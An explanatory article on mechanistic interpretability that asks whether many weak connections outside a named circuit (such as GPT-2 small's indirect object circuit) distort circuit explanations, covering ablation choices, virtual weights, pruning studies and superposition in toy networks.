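# How many weak connections can distort circuit explanations of neural networks

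## Circuits, modules and the connections around them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from those numbers how a network does what it does. Its researchers usually produce circuit explanations, in which they name a small part of the network and argue that this part produces a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. The rest of the network still feeds into the named part through a great many connections, most of them so weak that removing any single one makes no noticeable difference. Researchers disagree about whether these weak connections make a difference together.

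### Weights, activations and loss

A unit of a neural network (a neuron, in the simplest case) receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight and adds the products. It then passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. If the incoming activations are 3 and 0.5 and their weights are 0.2 and −1, the total is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Activations change with each input, while weights are fixed after training. Units that compute at the same stage form a layer.

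GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is a transformer, as are nearly all its successors. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its layers alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. MLPs are layers of neurons that work on each position separately.

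All of these components communicate through the residual stream. For each token position, the transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), and every head and MLP reads from that vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any point, the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers so far have added.

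The model uses the final state of the stream to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities. Its loss on one prediction, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.71 nats when p is 49%, and ln 4096, or about 8.32 nats, for an even guess over a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of that size until its average loss was about 3.33 nats, roughly the loss of an even guess among 28 tokens. An increase of 0.01 nats is small on this scale and lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%.

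### The indirect object circuit

Researchers usually draw a network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that they hold responsible for some behaviour. (Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, admits that the term is "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined".)

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that perform it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher,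 a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The proposed mechanism has three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Then the "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Including helper and backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads. It includes each head only at the token positions where that head matters, so it contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

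A module is any set of units that researchers have singled out as one working part, so the term is looser than "circuit". The three name movers form a module, and so would all 26 heads together. A circuit's complement is everything in the network outside the circuit. A boundary connection connects a unit inside a module with a unit outside it.

A circuit explanation implies that the named parts produce the behaviour and, though this gets less attention, that the rest of the network can be ignored. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) distinguishes the experiments that bear on each claim. Disabling the named parts should damage the behaviour if they are necessary, and they should reproduce it with everything else disabled if they are sufficient. Only the sufficiency test provides evidence about the rest of the network.

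Wang and colleagues ran the sufficiency test by disabling the heads outside the circuit. The logit gap between the right and wrong names shrank by 0.46, leaving 87% of it. For many purposes that is close enough, but the right name went from about 35 times as probable as the wrong one to about 22 times.

Wang and colleagues also left every MLP running, so the components they disabled outside the circuit were all attention heads. In early trials they had knocked out the MLPs one at a time, and the model still did the task well unless the missing MLP was the first. But when they knocked out the other eleven together, the model could no longer do the task at all.

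### What it means to disable the rest

In an ablation, an experimenter disables a component or connection of a network by replacing its signal with a substitute, then measures how the output changes. The experimenter has to choose what substitute to use.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces a component's activation with zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it and suspected this was because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average incoming signal as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the activation with the component's average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences had the same templates but three unrelated names, so no name appears twice and there is no right answer. The average over these sentences keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but loses the information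 about which name.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on one other input, and the experimenter repeats this with many inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, points out that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations. For example, suppose a component's activation is −1 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half, and it feeds a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the function outputs 0. With resampling, the function outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5.

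The claim that the rest of the network can be ignored means something different under each ablation method. If a circuit still works after zero ablation of the rest of the network, it doesn't need the rest at all. If it still works after mean ablation, it doesn't need the rest to vary from one input to the next, but it may still need a constant signal from it. Under resampling, the circuit has to work while the rest of the network behaves as if it were processing a different sentence.

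Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the indirect object circuit under several reasonable-looking variants of the original test. The original score was 87%, but some variants gave scores below 0% and others gave scores above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does. They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever decides that a name is due, while mean ablation suits someone who only wants to know how the model picks between the names.

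Neither ablation method consistently makes circuits look better. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, usually found much smaller circuits with zero ablation than with the alternative, at the same loss. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of the fly's visual system with 604 connections each, reports the opposite. The task was to reproduce the full model's response to moving patterns on at least six of eight clips. A greedy search over sets of up to 60 connections failed in all ten models when the rest of the network was set to zero. When the rest was held at its average for the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. However, only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to the output. The averages carried information about the clip, and the part of the network outside the set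 was supplying the answer.

Experimenters also have to choose whether to ablate whole components or single connections. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes the input of only one receiver. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five language models and scored them both strictly and leniently. Strict scoring kept only the connections in the circuit. Lenient scoring kept all outgoing connections from any component that had at least one outgoing connection in the circuit, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the most extreme case, most of the circuit's accuracy under lenient scoring therefore depended on connections that left its components but were not part of the circuit.

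### Virtual weights

The residual stream in a transformer connects almost every component to almost every later one, whereas a unit in a simple layered network connects only to the next layer. The stream is a running sum. When a head in layer 2 adds something to it, layer 3 can read that addition, and so can layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it out.

Elhage and colleagues showed how to calculate the strength of these long-range connections. Their method multiplies the matrix that the later layer uses to read from the stream (the read matrix) by the matrix that the earlier layer uses to write to it (the write matrix). The entries of the product are virtual weights, which give the direct effect of each earlier unit on each later one. In a small example, the stream has only two dimensions. Three earlier units, A, B and C, write to it, and each has one column in the write matrix. Three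 later units, P, Q and R, read from it, and each has one row in the read matrix.

```
   reads            writes             virtual weights
                   A   B   C              A     B     C
P  1.0  0.0                          P   1.0   0.0   0.60
Q  0.1  1.0    ×   1   0   0.6   =   Q   0.1   1.0   0.86
R  0.6  0.8        0   1   0.8       R   0.6   0.8   1.00
```

The virtual weight from A to Q, for example, is 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.1. Only the connection from B to P is exactly zero, because B writes only to the dimension that P does not read. A virtual weight is zero only when the write and read directions are at right angles, and three directions cannot all be at right angles to one another in two dimensions. Real models have far more units per dimension. Elhage and colleagues estimated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream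 have already written to it, and about as many have yet to read from it. Some overlap is unavoidable, especially under superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions.

The number of connections grows quickly as the units get finer. If the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 possible connections, judging by the circuit sizes and densities that Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, but roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

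Most of these connections lie outside any given module or on its boundary. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. The 26 heads in the indirect object circuit form 325 pairs with each other and 3,380 pairs with the other 130 components, if we ignore the fact that heads in the same layer do not feed into one another.

### Three things that "small" can mean

A connection is weak if its weight is small in magnitude. Its contribution on a given input is the weight times the activation of the sending unit. The effect of that contribution on the model's output also depends on everything else the model computes on that input.

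If a unit with an activation of 50 feeds the logit of "Mary" through a weight of only 0.02, it contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1 to that logit. A weight of 2 from a unit with zero activation contributes nothing. If "Mary" and "John" each had a probability of 50%, adding 1 to the logit of "Mary" would raise its probability to 73%. Adding 1 to the logit of a token whose logit is 15 below the highest would raise that token's probability from about 3 in ten million to about 8 in ten million, which nobody would notice.

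Turner and colleagues found a large weight that has hardly any effect. In their model, the token "IN" (as in "ACETYLCHOLINE") has its largest direct virtual weight to the token "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Other paths through the model lower the logit of "utions" so much that this weight's effect on the output probabilities is about a thousand times smaller than that of the weights from "IN" that have the most effect. The small effect it does have makes the predictions worse.

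Findings like this one support the view that most of these stray connections are noise, a by-product of packing too many features into too few dimensions, and that researchers should filter them out before trying to interpret the network. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) take this view with low confidence in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and warn that noise and real connections overlap in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate them. Chen and colleagues argue for a version of the opposing view, that weak connections are part of the computation. On this view, a behaviour emerges from many partly redundant pathways spread over the network, and a sparse circuit is only one selection from them. The two sides sometimes discuss different objects. Olah and colleagues mean virtual weights between individual features, while Chen and colleagues mean connections between whole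 attention heads and MLPs, each of which combines many virtual weights.

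## When many small contributions add up to a large one

Ten thousand contributions of magnitude 0.01 could add up to 100 or almost cancel out, depending mainly on whether they tend to rise and fall together. A correlation far too slight to notice between any two of them can be enough to make the total large.

### How the sum grows

Suppose a unit has n inputs that all have the same small weight w. Their joint contribution is w times the sum of the inputs. Its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) measures how much it changes from one text to the next, as does the square root of the variance, the standard deviation. Let each input have a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus one covariance for every ordered pair. Here there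 are n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ, so:

```
variance of the joint contribution  =  w² · (n + n(n − 1)ρ)
                                    =  n · w² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

The sum's standard deviation is w√n if the inputs are independent (ρ = 0) and w·n if they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Multiplying the number of inputs by 100 therefore multiplies the standard deviation by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

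Now take a unit with 4 strong inputs of weight 1 and 10,000 weak inputs of weight 0.01. The strong inputs are independent of each other and of the weak ones, so their sum has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The weak sum depends on ρ:

| Correlation among the weak inputs | Standard deviation of the weak sum | Weak inputs' share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% |
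| 0.0003 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 96% |
| 1 | 100 | 99.96% |

Tiny correlations have such a large effect because 10,000 inputs form almost 100 million ordered pairs. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 between two particular inputs would require several million samples. Removing the weak inputs one at a time wouldn't reveal these correlations either, because each removal changes the sum by about 0.01 in every row of the table.

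A correlation of 0.001 could arise if a common cause, such as whether the text is in French, accounted for 0.1% of each weak input's variance. No single input would be useful for detecting French. But when the weak inputs are added together, their separate fluctuations mostly cancel while the shared part accumulates, so the language of the text would account for about 91% of the sum's variance.

So far all the weights have had the same sign. In a real network, the contributions accumulate only if the signs of the weights match the pattern in the inputs. Training can produce this match, as *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains. A network starts with random weights unrelated to its inputs, so the products of weights and inputs have random signs and their sum grows as √n. Training then adjusts each weight in response to the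 data. If the adjustments tend to have the same signs as the inputs, the products tend to share a sign and their sum can grow as fast as n.

It was unclear whether this alignment would last through long training. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) split transformer weights into their random starting values and the changes made by training. Over about 2,000 batches, the alignment between these changes and the incoming activations often weakened, but it hardly depended on the network's width. The contribution of the changes therefore still grew roughly in proportion to n.

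Training can therefore have a large effect through minute changes. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs of size 1 and random starting weights of about 0.01, which together contribute about 1. If training changes each weight by just 0.0001, always in the direction of its input's sign, those changes also contribute 1. However, Haas and colleagues measured all the weights of a layer together, so their results don't show whether the smallest weights of a trained network are aligned too.

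### Constants, thresholds and cancellation

The variance formula leaves out the mean of the weak sum. If each weak input has a mean of 0.1, which is small next to its standard deviation of 1, the 10,000 inputs together add a constant 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10 to the unit's total. Mean ablation keeps this constant, while zero ablation removes it.

The effect depends on what the unit does with its total. Suppose it outputs zero unless the total exceeds 16, all inputs follow a normal distribution, and the weak ones have a correlation of 0.001. The total then averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3.9, and the unit is active on about 6% of texts. If an experimenter replaces the weak inputs with their averages, the standard deviation drops to 2 and the unit is active on only 0.13% of texts. If the experimenter sets the weak inputs to zero, the unit is practically never active, because the strong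 inputs would have to reach 16 by themselves, which is eight standard deviations above their mean. If the experimenter takes the weak inputs from a different text, the unit is active as often as before, but mostly on the wrong texts.

Some activation functions level off at high and low totals instead of cutting off at a threshold. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, rises from 0 to 0.76 as the total goes from 0 to 1, but by less than 0.0001 as it goes from 5 to 6. When the strong inputs have pushed a unit well into a flat region, a sum of 1 or even 3 from the weak inputs makes practically no difference. We should expect weak connections to matter most when the strong inputs nearly cancel out, because the same sum can then decide the outcome.

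Opposite signs can also make a weak sum harmless. If 5,000 of the weak weights are 0.01 and the other 5,000 are −0.01, both the constant and the shared signal cancel, and the standard deviation returns to about 1 even with a correlation of 0.001. But this cancellation requires both halves. Deleting all 10,000 weak inputs would leave the average total unchanged, whereas deleting only the positive half would lower it by 5. A circuit that includes only one half would therefore make the weak connections look important, although they mostly cancel in the intact network.

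Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied a small reasoning model with about 251,000 MLP neurons and found that the effects of disabling single neurons did not predict the effect of disabling them together. Disabling one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that rounding alone could cause. Results became repeatable only for groups of about 100 neurons, and disabling such a group raised the loss in 45 of 50 cases. But when Mishra disabled the same neurons one at a time and added up the effects, the total was negative for all 50 groups, implying a fall in the loss, and was typically about ten times the size of the group's real effect. Mishra attributes the mismatch to cancellation between neurons. Rounding error could also explain it, since each total adds up 100 readings that are mostly too small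 to trust, and a slight bias in the readings would explain why all 50 totals were negative.

A weak sum can also be harmless simply because the weights are small enough. With weights of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the 10,000 independent inputs would have a joint standard deviation of 0.1 against the strong inputs' 2, and a correlation of 0.001 would raise it only to 0.33. (Even then a transformer can magnify a small change, because it rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, a step known as layer normalisation.)

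### What happens when researchers delete small weights

Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller or faster. Its most common form, magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero, which zero-ablates many weak connections at once.

Engineers have long known that networks can do without most of their weights. Dekhovich, Sluiter and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Relief*, reduced an image classifier to under 2% of its connections and lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Instead of simply deleting the smallest weights, they scored each connection by the average size of its weight times its input, as a share of the total for the receiving neuron:

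```
                        average of |weight × input|
score of a connection = -------------------------------------------------
                        the same, summed over all inputs, plus |offset|
```

The offset is a constant that the neuron adds to its total. For each neuron, Dekhovich and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections until these made up a set share of the total score, typically 95%. Applied to the unit with 10,000 weak inputs, this rule would keep at least 9,480 of them. The weak inputs hold 100/104 of the total score because the score ignores signs, treating every contribution as if it pushed the same way. The rule removed a large share of the connections in real image classifiers, which suggests that their signals were concentrated in relatively few connections. But Dekhovich and colleagues retrained the network after each round of pruning, so their result shows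 that a network can learn to manage without most of its weak connections. It doesn't show whether the original network was using them.

Large language models seem to tolerate the removal of small weights less well, at least on hard tasks. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) compared these weights to DNA that biologists once dismissed as useless. They set the smallest weights of models such as Vicuna-7B to zero and tested the models on easier and harder versions of the same task. On the easier versions, they could remove about 10–15% of the weights with little loss in performance. For example, Vicuna-7B lost no accuracy on a multiple-choice exam with up to 14% of its weights removed when the prompt included five worked examples, but it did lose accuracy when the prompt included none. Removing the same share of weights generally reduced performance more on harder tasks.

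We would expect this if weak connections decide borderline cases, though Yin and colleagues did not test that mechanism. They did not find the same pattern when they rounded all the weights to fewer bits, which also disturbs every small weight. This may be because rounding errors have little systematic relation to the inputs, so their total grows roughly as √n, whereas deleting the small weights also deletes any signal they jointly carry.

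Yin and colleagues also tested whether further training could repair the damage. Models whose small weights had been deleted did worse than models that had kept them, even when training could make the deleted weights nonzero again. Freezing the small weights at their original values did much less harm. On the harder tasks, 70% of the weights could stay frozen with no visible drop in performance. So the values of the small weights seem to have mattered more than the freedom to adjust them. Pruning also probably did more than delete constants, because further training can replace a lost constant by changing a single offset.

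Later work agrees with the pattern of difficulty but casts some doubt on the claim that the damage is irreparable. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that after whole layers were removed, further training restored classification more readily than step-by-step reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), however, traced a substantial part of the lost accuracy in pruned reasoning models to a failure to stop. The models often reached the right answer but then kept looping until they reached the length limit. Adding a particular direction to the residual stream recovered some of the accuracy without retraining, so part of what pruning removed may have been close to a constant.

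The damage from pruning also depends on which weights are removed. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, masked each attention head in turn on a set of reasoning problems and used the drop in performance to guide pruning. With 10–20% of the weights removed, this usually preserved accuracy better than Wanda, a standard method that uses weights and activations but doesn't test the effect of removing a component. Mishra found a larger difference between ablation tests and weight size as guides to pruning. In one model, which had 336 heads and solved about 63% of a set of school maths problems, removing the 40 heads that mattered least in ablation tests halved accuracy, while removing 40 heads chosen by weight size alone reduced it to 1.2%.

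### Pruning around the indirect object circuit

None of these pruning studies checked what happened to a known circuit. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) checked the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. They deleted the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest input weights, about 11,000 neurons, and left the weights of the circuit's 26 heads unchanged.

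Before pruning, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 94.8% of 300 sentences. After pruning, it did so in only 17.7%, and the wrong name's logit was on average 2.5 higher than the right one's, which makes the wrong name about 12 times as probable. The circuit's heads were all still there, so checking only for their presence would not have revealed the problem. The name mover heads still copied names, but they copied the wrong one, and one of these heads gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the name it should have copied.

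This supports the view that the circuit depends on many minor units outside it, but there are several reasons for caution. Setting the neurons' weights to zero also removed any constants they supplied, and nobody measured the effect of each deleted neuron alone. The damage also extended far beyond this task, as the model's average loss on simple stories rose by nearly 1.9 nats.

The comparison with random pruning is harder to interpret. Deleting 30% of the neurons at random left accuracy at 35.6%, so the low-scoring neurons seem to have mattered more than average ones. However, Faumi and Sumanathilaka took the low-scoring neurons from anywhere in the model and the random ones equally from every layer, so pruning by score may have removed far more neurons from some layers than random pruning did. Their account is also inconsistent, because they say they removed the neurons with the smallest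 weights but attribute the damage to the loss of the largest weights.

### Fifty neurons that seemed to do the work of a hundred

A toy network from 2025 provides a clearer example of a module being credited with work that depended on small numbers elsewhere. Braun and colleagues trained it to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Each of its 100 inputs was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For an input x, the correct output was x + ReLU(x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A direct path carried x around the neurons to the output, so it seemed that the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x).

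Fifty neurons can do this perfectly for 50 of the inputs and ignore the rest, which gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs roughly equally. It looked as if the neurons had learned to handle the inputs jointly, which researchers call computation in superposition.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to the direct path. The network represented its inputs as 100 random directions in a stream of 1,000 dimensions, and read them back along the same directions. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, but they typically overlap by about 0.03. Each input therefore came back with small amounts of the other 99 mixed in, much as interference weights mix features in a language model. To produce the correct output, the neurons had to make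 up for this too:

```
what the neurons must supply for output i  =  ReLU(xᵢ)  +  Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ
```

Nearly all of the 9,900 off-diagonal entries in the mixing matrix M are small, but their combined effect is not small. A single active input leaks into 99 outputs, and the squares of these leaks add up to 0.033 on average. That is more than the margin by which the network beat the 50-neuron solution, which was about 0.023.

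An extra task ought to make the neurons' job harder, but here it turned out to be the source of the apparent gain. The researchers removed the direct path and wrote M into the correct answers instead, which let them change it at will. This simpler network behaved like the original. They then ran several controls:

- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the 50-neuron solution.
- With a random matrix in place of M, the advantage returned. If the random matrix was also symmetric, as the original is, the results were almost identical to the original ones.
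- As they increased the size of the random entries from zero, the error at first fell almost in a straight line. It rose again when the entries became large.
- They trained a network with M and then continued its training without M. The error immediately rose to that of the 50-neuron solution or above it.

The last control tested a suggestion by Braun and colleagues that the direct path only helped training find a good solution. If that had been true, the solution should have kept working after the researchers removed M. They also built weights from M alone, without training, and these too beat the 50-neuron solution, though by less than the trained network did.

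They could not fully explain how the neurons use M. The neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 directions associated with M's largest eigenvalues, so M evidently shaped what the neurons learned. The small entries influenced the module mainly by changing what training rewarded, which differs from the case of a language model circuit that receives weak signals from the rest of the network. Neurons do learn to share work in a later version of the toy network, which has no direct path and a loss that penalises large errors more heavily, so this case does not show that 50 neurons can never share the work of 100 functions.

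## Why trained networks have so many weak connections

The inputs of the 50-neuron network leaked into one another because the researchers had given them random directions. With 1,000 dimensions for 100 inputs, they could have prevented this by choosing directions at right angles to one another. That isn't possible in a language model, because it seems to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions.

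### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activation space. When the feature is active, it adds a vector in that direction to the layer's activations. They think the evidence for this assumption is good but don't treat it as obvious.

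In n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explain that when many more directions than dimensions share a space, their squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. A typical overlap is then about 0.06 in 256 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

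Superposition takes advantage of this. The drawback is that an active feature also looks like a slight activation of every feature it overlaps with. This matters little if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs, because overlapping features then rarely interfere with each other.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied the trade-off in a toy network that compresses n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

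```
h   =  Wx                       compress n features into m dimensions
x'  =  ReLU(Wᵀh + b)            recover them
    =  ReLU(WᵀWx + b)
```

Each feature in x is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and b contains one offset for each output. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap of directions i and j. This entry is also the virtual weight from input j to output i. The network only has to copy each feature to its own output, which requires only the diagonal entries, so the off-diagonal entries are interference weights.

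Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. The best way to spread out three directions in a plane is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between neighbours:

```
          1.0   −0.5   −0.5
WᵀW  =   −0.5    1.0   −0.5
         −0.5   −0.5    1.0
```

With the offsets at zero, and every active feature equal to 1, the network does this:

| Input | Before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
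|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When only one feature is active, the interference weights have no effect because ReLU removes the negative numbers they produce. They cause errors when two features are active and cancel the signal completely when all three are.

The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a dimension each, drop feature 3, and always output that feature's average value. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is p(1 − p) for this solution and 1.5p²(1 + p) for the triangle. The triangle has the lower error at p = 5% (0.004, compared with 0.048 for dropping a feature) and the higher error at p = 50% (0.56, compared with 0.25). The errors are equal when p is one third.

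The triangle depends on ReLU. Without it, even a single active feature would produce an error of 0.5, and a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in trained networks. Their linear networks kept only the m most important features, while the networks with ReLU represented more features as the data became sparser. With five features in two dimensions, the directions formed a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap by +0.31, and ReLU doesn't remove positive leaks. The networks learned slightly negative offsets, which cut off these small positive values, and slightly larger weights to make up for what the offsets subtract from the real signal.

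How small could the interference weights be? If all n directions have length 1, the squares of the entries of WᵀW add up to at least n²/m. (The matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which must add up to n, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal.) The diagonal accounts for n of this total, which leaves:

```
average squared overlap                        ≥  (n − m) / (m(n − 1))
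squared interference weights into one output   ≥  n/m − 1    (on average)
```

The triangle achieves the minimum of 1/4, or ±0.5 per weight. The second line depends only on the ratio of features to dimensions. So if a wider network represents proportionally more features, each interference weight gets smaller, but there are more of them and the sum of their squares stays the same.

### How overlap spreads from features to weights

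In a real network, weights usually connect two layers that each have overlapping features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah worked out how this affects the weights and called the effect weight superposition.

Suppose two layers each store three features as a triangle, and the network needs only one connection, from feature 1 in the first layer to feature 1 in the second, with weight 1. The simplest weight matrix that provides it reads along direction 1 and writes along direction 1. But features 2 and 3 of the first layer also lie partly along the direction that the matrix reads, and features 2 and 3 of the second layer lie partly along the direction that it writes. The virtual weights are products of these overlaps:

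```
               to 1     to 2     to 3
from 1         1.00    −0.50    −0.50
from 2        −0.50     0.25     0.25
from 3        −0.50     0.25     0.25
```

One intended connection has produced eight unintended ones. In a model with thousands of features per layer, it would produce millions, nearly all of them tiny. If the typical overlap is 0.06 in both layers, an intended weight of 1 adds about 0.004 to the virtual weight between two unrelated features. Every other intended weight adds a similar amount, positive or negative, and the observed virtual weight is the sum of all these contributions.

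These contributions can also be useful. If the network needs all three connections from a feature to its counterpart, each one strengthens the other two by 0.25. Olah noted that weights can interfere constructively in this way, whereas overlap between features had always seemed harmful.

These sums may not describe the weights correctly, so researchers may not be able to recover the intended weights by subtracting the sums. In a 2025 note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, turning 1 into 2 and −1 into −2, but adding the two intended weights would wrongly give 4. Olah and colleagues suspect that shared weights may sometimes behave more like a maximum than a sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026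 survey, points out that methods for splitting weights into components rely on the sum, and that nobody has tested whether these methods separate circuits from interference in cases where the amount of interference is known.

### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

Olah and colleagues trained the toy network on 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Its virtual weight matrix has 100 real weights on the diagonal and 9,900 interference weights elsewhere. If every direction had length 1, the typical interference weight would be 0.2 or more by the formula above. The squares of the 99 interference weights into one output would then add up to about 4, compared with 1 for the square of the real weight.

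The network can still recover its inputs because only about two features are active at a time. If the interference weights have mixed signs, their combined contribution to an output is typically about 0.16, while an active feature averages 0.5. With all 100 features active, that contribution would be about 1.15. The same weights that interfere little on this data would therefore overwhelm the signal on inputs with many active features.

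Olah and colleagues then trained a second network with a different random seed, which changed both its starting weights and its data, and plotted its weights against the first network's. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights were unrelated, so a positive one in the first network was as likely as not to be negative in the second. The researchers had stopped training early because this made the results look more like a language model's. When they trained for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly between the two networks, and the interference weights became more regular but still did not match.

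Researchers could ignore the small weights in this network because the real ones are larger. Olah and colleagues wanted a harder case, since the real and interfering weights had seemed to overlap in size in an earlier study of a language model's features. They built a network that has to compute y = ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features in 16 dimensions. The matrix A divides the features into eight groups and connects about a tenth of the pairs within each group, with strengths between 0 and 1. About 200 of its 16,384 weights are real. After training, many real weights were no larger than many interference weights, so no size cut-off could separate them. However, the researchers couldn't find a setup in which this overlap survived full training and the differences between two seeds were still informative, so it isn't clear how much of the problem comes from stopping training early.

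In a network with two sets of features that never occur together, the interference weights between the sets varied more than those within a set and included some very large negative ones. Negative weights between the sets don't raise the loss, because they only lower the outputs of absent features, and ReLU sets those outputs to zero. Training therefore does not keep these weights small. A large positive weight would make an absent feature look active and raise the loss.

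All of this comes from a note that Olah and colleagues call very preliminary. They ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a finished paper.

### Two definitions of interference

The interference weights in the toy network are easy to identify because the researchers chose the task. Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference for other networks.

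The first compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, the value it would have if training could set every virtual weight separately, without a bottleneck. Interference is the observed weight minus the ideal weight. If the ideal weight is 0.8 and the observed one is 0.6, the interference is −0.2.

Under the second definition, a weight is real if removing it noticeably raises the loss, and interference otherwise. The observed weight of 0.6 would probably count as real, since removing it takes away most of a useful connection. The first definition allows a single weight to be part real and part interference, but the second classifies it as entirely one or the other.

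The definitions can also disagree about whether a weight is interference. Suppose two features are almost always equal and share a single direction, so that all four entries of their WᵀW are 0.5. Each output then gets half its value from its own feature and half from the other. An ideal network with enough room would copy each feature separately, so the first definition counts the cross-connections as interference. But removing one would halve an output, so the second definition counts it as real. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that toy networks without enough room merged correlated pairs in this way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) works out the general case, in which the overlap between correlated features supports each signal in proportion to the variance they share. The usual description of interference as noise fits features that are sparse and nearly unrelated.

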